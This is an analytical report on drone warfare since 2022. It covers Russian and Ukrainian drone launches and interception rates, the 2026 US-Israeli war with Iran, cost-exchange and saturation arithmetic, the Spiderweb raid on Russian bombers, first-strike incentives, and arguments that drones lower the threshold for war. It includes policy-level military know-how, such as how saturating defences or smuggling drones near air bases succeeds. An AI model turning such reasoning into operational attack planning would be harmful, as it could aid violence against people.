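| October 2026 | 5,984 | 19,105 |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 15,848 |

The anonymous newsletter Owl Insight lists more missiles shot down than launched in November, so its missile totals for that month cannot be right. Its drone totals are more plausible because they are sums of daily reports that anyone can check.

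Russia launched only slightly more drones in November 2026 than in July 2025, but they had become faster. About 44 percent of the November drones, 2,809 in all, were jet-powered versions of the Shahed. That was far below the 6,500 that Ukraine's prime minister had warned of (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*), but enough to affect how many got through. Ukraine reported downing 2,062 of the jets, or 73 percent, and 3,222 of the other 3,612 drones, or 89 percent, although the second group included some decoys. In total, 1,137 drones got past the defences that month.

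Ukraine, which has no heavy bombers and few long-range missiles, now sends drones into Russia in still larger numbers. Russia reported shooting down 1,336 on the night before 16 November and 1,441 the following night. ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) described the first attack as apparently one of Ukraine's largest overnight barrages. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Russian launches, because they count claimed shootdowns and Owl Insight considers them heavily manipulated. Damage on the ground is better evidence that many drones get through. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) recorded that nearly half of the month's attacks hit the oil and gas industry and affected around 60 percent of Russia's refining capacity. "Affected" covers anything from a burnt storage tank to a long shutdown, so the output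 Russia lost was probably much smaller.

Russian operators flew long-range drones by live video through Starlink, the American satellite internet service, until Ukraine restricted their access in February 2026. Zagorodnyuk argues that because operators can look around and pick another target, which a cruise missile does not allow, such drones should not be thought of as cheap cruise missiles.

#### Drones against drones and aircraft

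Both sides now use drones to bring down other drones. In 2024 Ukrainian crews began ramming Russian reconnaissance aircraft with FPVs, because those aircraft directed artillery from heights that machine guns could not reach and cost too little to justify a large missile. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were building faster interceptors to catch Shaheds. Radar shows the operator where to send the interceptor, and the operator then steers it by video into the target or close enough to explode beside it. The interceptor has to be faster than its target. At 300 km/h it gains two kilometres a minute on a Shahed flying at 180 km/h, but it gains nothing on an equally fast jet drone. This probably explains part of the difference between the two November interception rates. According to Zagorodnyuk, American bases in the Middle East have adopted some of Ukraine's methods.

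A few drones have brought down crewed aircraft. Ukraine's security service published video in August 2024 of an FPV drone hitting a Russian Mi-28 attack helicopter in flight, and a Ukrainian drone brigade reported destroying a Mi-8 transport helicopter the same way in September 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Ukrainian sea drone, a remotely steered speedboat, shot down a Mi-8 over the Black Sea with a missile on 31 December 2024, and that its sea drones destroyed two Su-30 fighters near the Russian port of Novorossiysk in May 2025. In December 2025 Ukrainian drone crews showed pictures of a Russian Shahed drone carrying an R-60 air-to-air missile, which could threaten the helicopters that hunt Shaheds.

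These numbers are small, and most come from the side that made the kill. The FPVs caught helicopters flying low and slowly, while the boats fired missiles from waters where Russian pilots did not expect launchers. None of the incidents was a dogfight. Still, aircraft have fewer safe places to fly when they have to avoid fishing-boat-sized launchers at sea and quadcopters near the front.

#### How far crewed aircraft stay from the front

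In Ukraine, ground-based missiles did more than drones to push jets back. In the first days of the 2022 invasion, Russian jets flew deep into the country at medium altitude. Justin Bronk and colleagues at RUSI found that these flights largely stopped in early March, once Ukrainian missile units had recovered from the opening strikes. Since 2023 Russian jets have mostly released glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance, from about 40 to 70 km away. Ukrainian jets face Russian fighters and missiles with longer range, and usually approach the front very low.

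Neither air force can therefore operate freely over the other's territory. This was already true before FPVs became numerous, and the drones filled the gap left by the jets. Zagorodnyuk describes the sky over Ukraine as a set of layers, each contested separately. One side may keep enemy jets out of the upper layers and still be unable to stop quadcopters flying a hundred metres above its trenches.

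### Iran, Israel and the United States

According to the Israeli military, Iran launched about 170 drones and some 150 missiles in its first direct attack on Israel, in April 2024, and no drone reached Israeli territory. Slow drones take hours to fly from Iran to Israel, which gave Israel and its allies ample time to shoot them down.

Israel struck first in the twelve-day war of June 2025. On the opening night, its agents inside Iran used small drones against air defences and missile launchers to support a much larger attack by crewed jets. Within days, Israeli jets were flying over Tehran. Israel reported losing several drones and no crewed aircraft. It counted about 1,000 Iranian drones, only one of which hit a building in Israel.

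The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and the Israeli air force hit more than 750, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. At first the Americans relied heavily on scarce long-range missiles. Between the seventh and tenth days, Iranian defences over large parts of the country became so weak that crewed aircraft could fly there with few limits and drop cheaper short-range bombs. The pace then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

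American drones did a large share of the bombing. The EurAsian Times (2026) quotes the head of the US Air Force, General Wilsbach, as saying that no other aircraft came close to the Reaper drone in the number of strikes on Iran, though he gave no figure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* reported early in the war that Iran had downed about ten Reapers, and that using them had helped to keep crewed fighters from being shot down over hostile territory.

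The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) counts 42 U.S. aircraft lost or damaged by mid-May, based on official statements and news reports. Of these, 25 were drones: 24 Reapers and a naval surveillance drone that crashed in an accident. The 17 crewed aircraft were lost or damaged for more varied reasons.

| Cause | Crewed aircraft lost or damaged |
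|---|---|
| Iranian fire on missions over Iran | 4: an F-15E and an A-10 lost, an F-35A and a rescue helicopter damaged |
| Iranian missiles and drones striking an air base | 6: five tankers and a radar plane damaged |
| Friendly fire | 3 F-15Es lost over Kuwait |
| Incident in friendly airspace | 2 tankers, one of which crashed and killed its crew of six |
| US forces destroyed them on the ground in Iran | 2 special operations transports |

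Iran thus hit more crewed aircraft on the ground in Saudi Arabia than over its own territory. Unlike a Reaper, the one F-15E that it shot down had a crew to rescue. Both crew members survived, but during the search for them the United States lost the A-10 and the two transports, and the helicopter was damaged.

Reaper losses continued after the April ceasefire, which did not hold fully. In June, *US troops, families adjust to new normal of Iran war* (Stewart, 2026) described exchanges of fire every few days while the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. By early December the total had reached 69 drones, according to a New York Times figure cited in *Iran war costs US 69 military drones since February, NYT reports* (2026). Press TV's *US has suffered far greater military losses in war on Iran* (2026), an Iranian state media report on the same story, breaks the total down into 51 Reapers and 18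 Gray Eagles, a smaller related drone that the US Army flies. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claim 58 Reapers and 20 Gray Eagles. The two sides' figures are unusually close, given that both have reasons to skew them.

These figures imply that the United States lost 24 Reapers in the first 40 days and about 27 in the following eight months, or roughly one every nine days. Iran had lost most of its large radars and missile batteries by then, but a small mobile launcher is often enough to bring down a Reaper.

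By the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Launches then fell steeply. CSIS attributes this partly to strikes on launchers and stocks and partly to confusion after Iran's leaders were killed in the opening attack, though Iran may also have been saving its remaining weapons. The Gulf states reported stopping 80 to 90 percent of what was fired at them, which would match Ukraine's best rates.

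US Central Command counted more than 6,000 one-way attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles that were intercepted across the region, The Jerusalem Post reports. The United Arab Emirates alone faced 2,819 drones and missiles, more than twice as many as Kuwait, according to Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states*. In Saudi Arabia, most of the intercepted weapons were heading for the oil-producing east or for particular oil facilities.

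American and Israeli control of the sky over Iran reduced this bombardment but did not end it. Crews can launch a Shahed from the back of a lorry, which a jet has to find before it can attack. In early December, nine months after the war began, Stephen N R (2026) reported in *Hormuz turns into war zone* that 15 ships had come under attack in the Strait of Hormuz despite American protection.

### The Red Sea and Sudan

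The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, have no modern air force. From November 2023 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and near the Red Sea with missiles, one-way attack drones and explosive boats. Most large shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa to avoid the attacks. American warships shot down most of what the Houthis fired, and American aircraft bombed Yemen from March to May 2025. The Houthis shot down seven American Reaper drones that spring, according to Task & Purpose. They sank two more ships in July, after the bombing ended.

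In Sudan, both the army and the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it has fought since April 2023, use foreign-supplied drones. Drones helped the army retake Khartoum in March 2025. In May the paramilitaries responded with several days of drone attacks on Port Sudan, the army's temporary capital, hitting fuel depots and the airport. The city is hundreds of kilometres from any territory they held, and before the war they had no aircraft that could have reached it.

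### How the 2022 argument has held up

For large reusable drones, later events support nearly every point in Calcara and colleagues' 2022 article. The TB2 became less useful once Russia organised its defences. The Reaper could bomb Iran heavily because American and Israeli jets and missiles had broken the main air defences, and the remaining defences still shot down Reapers for months. An air force using such aircraft needs either the supporting forces that the article lists or a weak opponent.

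One-way attack drones and FPVs fit the argument less well. Competent air defence shoots them down too, and Ukraine downs more than four in five of the long-range drones that Russia sends. In the competition between hiders and finders, losing aircraft is a serious setback, but these are destroyed in use anyway. Russia lost 82 percent of its long-range drones in November 2026, yet it had launched more than in October. An air force that lost bombers at that rate would soon stop flying. One-way weapons are better judged by how many get through for a given effort than by the share that survives.

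Wars since 2022 have given some support to the claim that drones help weak states match strong ones. The Houthis and the Sudanese paramilitaries can now strike targets that once only a state with an air force could reach, and Ukraine can damage refineries far inside Russia. But Russia builds the same weapons in huge numbers, and Iran's thousands of drones did not stop its enemies from flying over Tehran. Drones have given weaker sides a way to hurt stronger ones, but have not made them equally strong.

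Close combat has changed more than the 2022 article suggested, though it has not disappeared. Most soldiers killed near the Ukrainian front are now killed by drones whose operators they never see, but small groups of infantry still have to take and hold ground.

Zagorodnyuk believes that a revolution is under way, but he agrees with Calcara and colleagues that drones work only as part of a larger system. In Ukraine this includes Delta, software that combines reports from drones, sensors and soldiers on one shared map. He also thinks that the present technology favours the defender, contrary to the old claim that drones would help attackers. By his definition, a revolution in warfare occurs when established methods stop producing the results that armies expect, as has happened in Ukraine with massed armoured attacks under friendly air cover. Calcara and colleagues asked whether drones by themselves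 shift the balance between attackers and defenders or between strong and weak. Someone could accept both sets of findings whether or not they call the result a revolution.

The larger disagreement is about whether drones affect the outcomes of wars. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security concluded in *Drones Are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine but in an Evolutionary Fashion* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that drones had not fundamentally changed the character of war. A 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argued that they add new tactical abilities but "fail to influence strategic outcomes". The two wars with the most drones were both unfinished in December 2026, which fits this view. But if drones have kept Ukraine from losing, or have kept the Strait of Hormuz dangerous for nine months against the strongest navy in the world, those are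 strategic effects too. This is hard to settle because there is no way to observe the same wars without drones. *The drone revolution?*, a journal article on this dispute, also points out that most studies of drone effectiveness draw on American interventions, which offer few general lessons.

### Control, denial and bombardment

Drones have had their greatest effect on long-range bombardment. Before 2022, only states with bombers or expensive missiles could hit dozens of targets several hundred kilometres away in one night, and very few could do so night after night. Russia, Ukraine and Iran have all done this with drones, and movements without an air force have done it on a smaller scale. The bombardment has not forced any of their enemies to surrender, but governments can now sustain it for years.

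Drones have changed air denial mainly at low altitude. Above a few thousand metres, ground-based missiles keep jets away, as they did in earlier wars. Closer to the ground, small drones now endanger helicopters near the front and troops moving below. Unlike a missile battery, they can also attack from the airspace they deny to the enemy. Control of the upper air is therefore less useful to an army than it used to be, because fighters overhead do not protect a column from quadcopters.

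No side in these wars has won control of the air with drones. Israel in 2025, and Israel and the United States in 2026, gained it in Iranian airspace with crewed fighters, stealth aircraft, long-range missiles and good intelligence. Drones helped by acting as decoys, attacking radars and taking over many of the strikes once Iran's air defences had been weakened. In Ukraine, neither air force could defeat the other side's air-defence missiles, and millions of drones have not given either side control.

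There is almost no evidence on whether uncrewed jets could do better. Nearly all the aircraft in this record were either steered by an operator watching video or flew to coordinates set before launch. Software guided some small drones in the last seconds, but Zagorodnyuk, though an enthusiast, calls fully autonomous weapons immature and writes that they often perform below expectations in battle. The American CCAs have so far fired only at simulated targets. The Reaper's losses over Iran are a poor guide to how many CCAs would survive, because CCAs are meant to be much faster. The success of cheap Shaheds is an equally poor guide to how CCAs would perform, since no air force can afford to expend CCAs by the thousand.

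## Cheap attack, costly defence and the reward for striking first

Defenders shoot down most long-range drones, so launching them makes sense only if stopping them is expensive or there are too many to stop. Critics argue that both are often true, and that weapons that are cheap to launch and costly to stop also give an advantage to whoever launches first.

### What it costs to stop one drone

Analysts measure the expense with the cost-exchange ratio: what the defender spends to stop an attack, divided by what the attacker spends to make it. For a single drone,

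cost-exchange ratio = (interceptors fired × price of each) ÷ price of the drone.

The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is above 1 when the defender spends more. Korte (2026), in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes, gives the usual prices of roughly $50,000 for a Shahed-136 drone and about $4 million for a Patriot missile. Firing one Patriot at each drone makes the ratio 80. Crews often fire two missiles at a target in case the first misses, which makes it 160.

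Some interceptors are cheaper. The US military paid $130,000 each in 2025 for the Coyote, a small anti-drone interceptor, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* Press reports put the laser-guided 70 mm rocket that American jets have fired at Houthi drones at roughly $25,000 to $40,000. Ukrainian manufacturers have quoted a few thousand dollars for interceptor drones. The table uses mid-range prices for these rockets and interceptor drones. It assumes two shots per attacking drone for missiles and rockets, and three for interceptor drones because they are expected to miss more often.

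| Interceptor | Price each | Fired per drone | Ratio against a $50,000 drone | Ratio against a $20,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 2 | 160 | 400 |
| Coyote | $130,000 | 2 | 5.2 | 13 |
| Laser-guided rocket | $30,000 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Anti-aircraft guns are also cheap to fire, but they reach only a few kilometres, so an army needs a gun and a crew beside every place it wants to protect. None of these prices includes radars, launchers or people.

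The ratio also leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. Suppose a Shahed has an even chance of destroying a parked F-35A worth $92 million. The expected loss is $46 million, and a Patriot that works 80 percent of the time cuts it by about $37 million. The Patriot is therefore worth its $4 million price, even though it costs 80 times as much as the Shahed. Some equipment is worth more than its price because nobody can replace it quickly. For example, the United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude, according to Small Wars Journal.

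The price of the drones also understates the attacker's costs. The attacker must find the target, plan a route around the defences, and move and launch the drones, most of which never arrive. In November 2026 about 11 percent of Russia's slower drones got past Ukraine's defences, so Russia had to launch roughly nine for each one that got through. At $50,000 apiece, that is about $460,000 per arrival. About 27 percent of the jet-powered drones got through, so Russia could pay about two and a half times as much for each of them and get the same number of arrivals for its money.

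### Saturation

Even a defender with unlimited money can run out of interceptors. Suppose 100 drones approach a city that has 60 interceptors, each of which succeeds 80 percent of the time. If crews aim each interceptor at a different drone, they stop 48 on average. The other 52 get through, 12 because an interceptor missed and 40 because there were no interceptors left to fire at them.

Once the interceptors are gone, every additional drone arrives. If the attacker sends 200 drones instead of 100, 152 get through, so doubling the attack nearly triples the damage. Extra interceptors sharply reduce the damage. With 120, the crews can fire once at each of 100 drones, miss 20, and use the remaining 20 interceptors on those, so only four get through. This assumes the crews have time to see which shots missed and fire again.

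The attacker also chooses where to concentrate its drones. If the defender has to split 60 interceptors evenly among three cities, each city has 20. If 100 drones then attack one of those cities, 84 get through.

Launchers can run out of interceptors before the national stockpile does. According to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, a THAAD battery carries 48 interceptors, eight on each of six launchers, so two batteries can fire 96 before reloading. The number of pilots may limit the use of interceptor drones, since a pilot normally steers one at a time. Russia adds cheap decoys to its raids to exploit these limits.

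### Interception rates and missile stocks

Ukraine publishes the fullest record of interceptions. The figures come from the side doing the shooting, and some include drones that jamming sent astray.

| Period | What Russia launched | Share Ukraine says it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Long-range drones | 80.2% |
| March 2026 | Long-range drones | 90% |
| October 2026 | Slower Shaheds / jet-powered Shaheds | 89% / 66% |
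| One week in late November 2026 | Slower drones / jet-powered Shaheds | 91% / 77% |
| September to November 2026 | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | 8% |

The first two figures are from Kossov (2026), *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*. The October figures are from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. Its count of 6,473 launches that month is higher than the total from the air force's daily reports.

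Interceptor drones account for much of the improvement in early 2026. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, report that these drones flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, after which its launches fell noticeably. It then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine stopped fell again.

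Ukraine's interception rate against jet drones has since partly recovered. In early December the country's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put it at 80 percent, but called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). In the late-November week, 255 jet drones got past the defences, compared with about 70 other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

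Ballistic missiles are a different problem because very few weapons can stop them. Ukraine intercepted 26 in three months, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Ukraine has received about 600 Patriot interceptors since 2022 and reportedly has few left, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*.

The fighting with Iran used up American stocks of interceptors. In June 2025 Iran fired around 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, and the United States reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-launched SM-3s in response. CSIS puts the price of a THAAD interceptor at $15 million, so the THAAD interceptors alone cost over $2 billion.

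The 2026 war was larger. The United States began it with 2,330 of the newest Patriot missiles and fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in the first 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal. FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) counts at least 1,700 fired by the whole coalition in five weeks. Korte reports that by late July the United States had an estimated 759 to 827 Patriots left, and 234 to 278 of its 452 THAAD interceptors.

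The United States bought an average of nearly 270 of these Patriot missiles a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, it would need more than five years to replace what it had used by July. The Army has since agreed a seven-year, $58 billion deal to build them faster, but each missile arrives about three and a half years after it is ordered. In August an American defence official and a NATO official described the shortage of interceptors in Europe as "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026).

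Iranian ballistic missiles, rather than $50,000 drones, were mainly responsible for depleting America's $4 million missiles. J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), summarising a CSIS report, attributes two-thirds of Patriot use to ballistic missiles. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, finds no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, whereas cheaper weapons can stop a Shahed drone. In the Red Sea, the US Navy relied on expensive interceptors at first and later used cheaper ones to shoot down more of the Houthi drones and missiles.

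The Patriot comparison therefore describes a defender with no cheaper weapon available. For that defender, the main loss from firing at a drone is an interceptor that could have stopped a ballistic missile the following week.

### Why parked aircraft tempt an attacker

A fighter is hard to hit in the air, but it spends most of its time parked, usually at one of a few large, well-known bases. There it is easy to hit, and a small warhead can wreck it.

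If two rivals have 60 fighters each, and a surprise swarm attack would destroy half of the other side's fighters, whichever side strikes first will then have 60 against 30. Each government may come to expect an attack, if only because the other has the same fear. Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The danger depends heavily on how exposed the aircraft are. If both sides shelter and scatter their fighters and keep gun crews on alert, a swarm might destroy only six. The side that struck first would then have 60 aircraft against 54, an advantage few governments would start a war for.

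A Shahed takes five hours to cover 900 km, which gives a defender with working radar time to get its aircraft into the air. A swarm can surprise a base only if it is launched from nearby, which usually means smuggling it there first. Ukraine did this in June 2025, and Israel's agents did it on a smaller scale in Iran twelve days later.

### Ukraine's raid of 1 June 2025

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, spent 18 months preparing an operation it called Spiderweb. It smuggled 117 FPV drones and their explosives into Russia and packed them into wooden containers assembled there. Commercial trucks carried the containers near the target air bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five targets: Olenya in the Arctic, Belaya in Siberia, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in central Russia, and Ukrainka in the Far East.

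On 1 June the container roofs opened by remote control and the drones took off. They used ordinary autopilot software that can send data over mobile phone networks, so the pilots may have been sitting in Ukraine. Janes thinks the drones flew to their target areas on autopilot and pilots then took over to aim at particular aircraft. However, the SBU said at the time that software finished some attacks after the signal failed. One video shows a drone passing under a cruise missile that was already hanging from a bomber's wing.

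The planned attack on Ukrainka did not happen because the load exploded on the way. Russia's defence ministry said it had repelled the attacks in three regions, but admitted that aircraft had caught fire in Murmansk and Irkutsk, where the Olenya and Belaya air bases are.

How many aircraft Russia lost is still in dispute.

| Who counted | Destroyed | Total hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian officials | At least 13 | 41 |
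| US officials | Around 10 | Up to 20 |
| Janes, from video and satellite images | 12 | 14, and possibly 22 |
| The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet | 15 | Up to 23 |

The American figures come from Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), and the last row comes from The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*. The SBU first said 41 bombers had been destroyed, with more than $7 billion in damage, CBS News reported, but Ukrainian government sources later said 41 was the number hit.

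The counts of destroyed aircraft, between 10 and 15, are close enough to trust. Janes identified seven Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport, and *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the same list. The count of damaged aircraft is much less certain, because a drone's video ends when the drone explodes and a satellite image may not show a hole in a wing.

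President Zelensky said that the raid had hit 34 percent of Russia's cruise missile carriers. That figure may come from dividing 41 aircraft by CSIS's count of 126 for the whole bomber fleet, which gives 33 percent. By the Janes count, Russia permanently lost 11 of the 126, or 9 percent. It cannot easily replace them because both types went out of production long ago.

If each of the 117 drones cost a few hundred dollars, like an ordinary FPV, the total would be less than $60,000. The cost-exchange ratio looks astonishing, but it leaves out a year and a half of secret work by people who risked their lives inside Russia. Ukraine could not repeat the raid the next month just by spending another $60,000.

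### The raid and Russia's nuclear forces

The Tu-95 can carry nuclear cruise missiles, so the raid is also relevant to the long-standing worry that a first strike could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could use them.

Spiderweb came nowhere near that, because Russia could have retaliated just as devastatingly after the attack as before it. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia deploys about 1,796 strategic warheads, some 1,600 of them on submarines and land-based missiles. Only about 200 are at bomber bases, and the bombers do not normally carry them.

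Ukraine may also have chosen its targets carefully. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces quoted by Meduza (2025), noted that the strikes seemed limited to aircraft types that bomb Ukraine and spared the Tu-160, which reportedly does not. However, Ukraine said it had attacked Tu-160s, and the truck that burned was on its way to a strategic bomber base. Liang found no images of a damaged Tu-160.

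Under its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia may consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. CSIS judged that the raid met this condition but found no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture. The doctrine also covers a mass launch of aircraft, including uncrewed ones, across Russia's border. Ukraine now sends more than a thousand drones into Russia on some nights, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, so this wording seems to be more a warning than a threshold for nuclear use.

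Russia's reactions to Ukrainian strikes have depended more on who helped than on what was hit. It responded mildly when Ukraine destroyed Tu-22M3 bombers with its own drones in 2023. When Ukraine struck Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, Russia blamed the United States for supporting the attack, and a deputy foreign minister threatened it with an "asymmetrical" response. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia that November, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine, armed with conventional warheads.

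Attacks on other targets could be more dangerous. In *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, Hoffmann expects that destroying a missile submarine in dock would cross a significant threshold for Moscow. Attacks on early-warning radars may be more dangerous still. These radars are large, fixed and few, and a government that suddenly loses them cannot tell whether a nuclear attack is coming next.

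*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* takes a gloomier view of the raid, arguing that it mattered most because nuclear weapons failed to deter a non-nuclear attack on the forces that carry them. A cautious enemy could reduce a nuclear arsenal a little at a time without ever doing enough to justify a nuclear reply.

Russia responded by moving its bombers. Kristensen and colleagues found from satellite images that the Tu-160s are now scattered over several bases, while most Tu-95s have gone to Ukrainka. Belaya's distance from Ukraine did not protect it, and putting most of a fleet at one base offers an attacker a better target, so moving the Tu-95s to Ukrainka helps only if Russia also guards the roads around the base. American bases have similar weaknesses. CSIS notes that defences against small drones are thinner at bases in the United States than at those abroad, and that using them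 in the United States requires new legal powers and cooperation between several agencies.

### Drones that are hard to destroy first

The opposing argument is that crews can hide Shaheds in sheds and launch them from trucks, so a surprise attack that wrecks every air base in a country may miss most of its drones.

Striking first gives an attacker an advantage when each weapon it uses destroys more than one of the enemy's, or something far more valuable than itself. A base with 60 fighters is that kind of target, but a truck with five Shaheds, worth perhaps $250,000, rarely is, and the attacker has to find it first. The best test so far is Iran, which lost control of much of its airspace within ten days, yet ships in the Strait of Hormuz were still coming under attack nine months later. A government that knows its drones will survive has less reason to launch them in a panic.

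Drones sitting in one depot, however, are as exposed as parked jets, and strikes on Iran's stocks helped to cut its launches. Drones that survive are useful for retaliation only if enough of them get through to hurt the attacker.

Large numbers of drones can also help the side defending territory, and American planning for Taiwan relies partly on this. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told The Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month to buy time for other forces. An invading army would have to cross about 130 km of open water at the narrowest point, in ships that are slow, expensive and hard to hide, while the defender's drones could wait under cover on shore. If Chinese leaders expect to lose much of the fleet on the way, the drones may deter them from invading without threatening the mainland.

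The plan has weak points. The drones must be on or near the island before the war starts, because resupplying it under blockade would be difficult. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025 but reportedly had hundreds by then. China can build more drones than any other country and could use them against Taiwan's airfields. The United States also has too few interceptors for a war with China, according to *US doesn't have enough interceptors for war with China* (Tucker, 2026), so a mass attack could overwhelm the defending side too.

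### When striking first pays, and what cheap interceptors change

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that rivals are safer when defending is easier than attacking and when each can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drones make it hard to tell them apart, since a Shahed that could sink a landing ship could also hit an airfield. Whether defending is easier than attacking depends on what each side has left exposed.

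Two countries that both rely on a few open air bases, within reach of each other's hidden launchers, have good reason to fear a surprise attack. The reward for striking first shrinks if they build shelters, spread their aircraft over many airfields and keep a reserve of drones that would survive. It shrinks further if the attacker must cross water or a long stretch of monitored airspace. Most real rivals have some of these weaknesses and some of these protections. Russia lost irreplaceable bombers to a surprise attack in 2025 but went on launching thousands of drones a month from sites that Ukraine could not shut down.

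Cheap interceptors help the defender most against slow drones coming from far away. An interceptor that works 80 percent of the time costs less per kill than a $50,000 drone if its price is under $40,000, and Ukraine's cost far less. Having many interceptors also keeps defences from being saturated, provided there are enough crews and radars. But such a lead may not last. Ukraine was winning this contest in May 2026, and by July Russia had a faster drone that many of the interceptors could not catch.

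Better defence can make a first strike more tempting. In the earlier example, the country with 60 interceptors might consider attacking its enemy's 100 drones first. If it waits, 52 drones get through. If it first destroys 40 on the ground, its interceptors can engage all the remaining 60 and only 12 get through, which a reckless government might accept. Without interceptors, the same strike would still leave 60 drones to come, so the country would have a much stronger reason for caution. With 120 interceptors, it would suffer about four hits if it waited and two or three if it attacked, so it would gain almost nothing by going first. Partial defences are therefore the most worrying, and a country building up its stock of interceptors has to pass through that stage.

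Interceptors help least against an attack like Spiderweb. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h from a truck 5 km away reaches the runway in three minutes, and the crews on the base may not know they are under attack until the first bomber is burning. Shelters, nets, scattered parking and searches of nearby trucks would protect the aircraft better than interceptors.

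## Whether sparing pilots makes leaders readier to use force

A government that fears a surprise attack may strike first even though it expects heavy losses. Critics of drones also worry that governments facing no such danger will attack because they risk so little. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and within days President Clinton announced that US forces would leave Somalia. A president who risks losing only uncrewed aircraft has less reason to fear a repeat, and may order attacks in disputes he would otherwise have left alone.

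### The threshold argument

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps base the argument on democratic consent. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) quotes their warning that leaders who want to start a war may, as a matter of prudence, no longer need "popular permission". Leaders might still owe the public an explanation, but they would not need its approval to stay in office.

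Kaag and Kreps call this a moral hazard, a term from insurance. People with theft insurance may grow careless about locking their doors because the insurer will cover the loss. Similarly, a government with drones can shift the harm from a needless or failed attack onto people in the country it attacks.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, extend the argument to weapons that need no operator. Even assuming that such weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, they argue, the danger grows as the weapons improve, because better weapons can replace more soldiers and so make it still easier to win public support for war at home. For example, if autonomous weapons cut the deaths in a typical war from 1,000 to 400 but governments fought more than two and a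 half times as many wars, total deaths would rise.

Critics expect less protest at home when a government invades or intervenes in a much weaker country. Between major powers, they expect more small clashes, any of which might grow. They also expect weak states that cannot kill the attacker's soldiers to turn to terrorism and assassination instead, so civilians in the attacking country would suffer some of the harm that its army avoided.

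Walsh and Schulzke's main remedy is to require large numbers of human troops to fight alongside the machines. This would keep soldiers in danger partly so that the prospect of their deaths restrains politicians. The philosopher Bradley Strawser, whom they cite as an opposing view, holds that armed forces have a moral duty to protect their own people as far as they can. On that view, the remedy wrongs the soldiers, and voters and parliaments should restrain politicians by other means.

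### What cheaper war does to bargaining

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out what has become the standard model of how costs affect the choice between war and peace. He started from the puzzle of why governments fight. War destroys lives and money, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it in a war, but would lose the equivalent of 0.2 in lives, money and political support by fighting. It can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from war. If A already holds half the territory, worth 0.5, it has no reason to fight. If drones cut its losses to 0.05, war is worth 0.55 to A, which is more than the half it holds.

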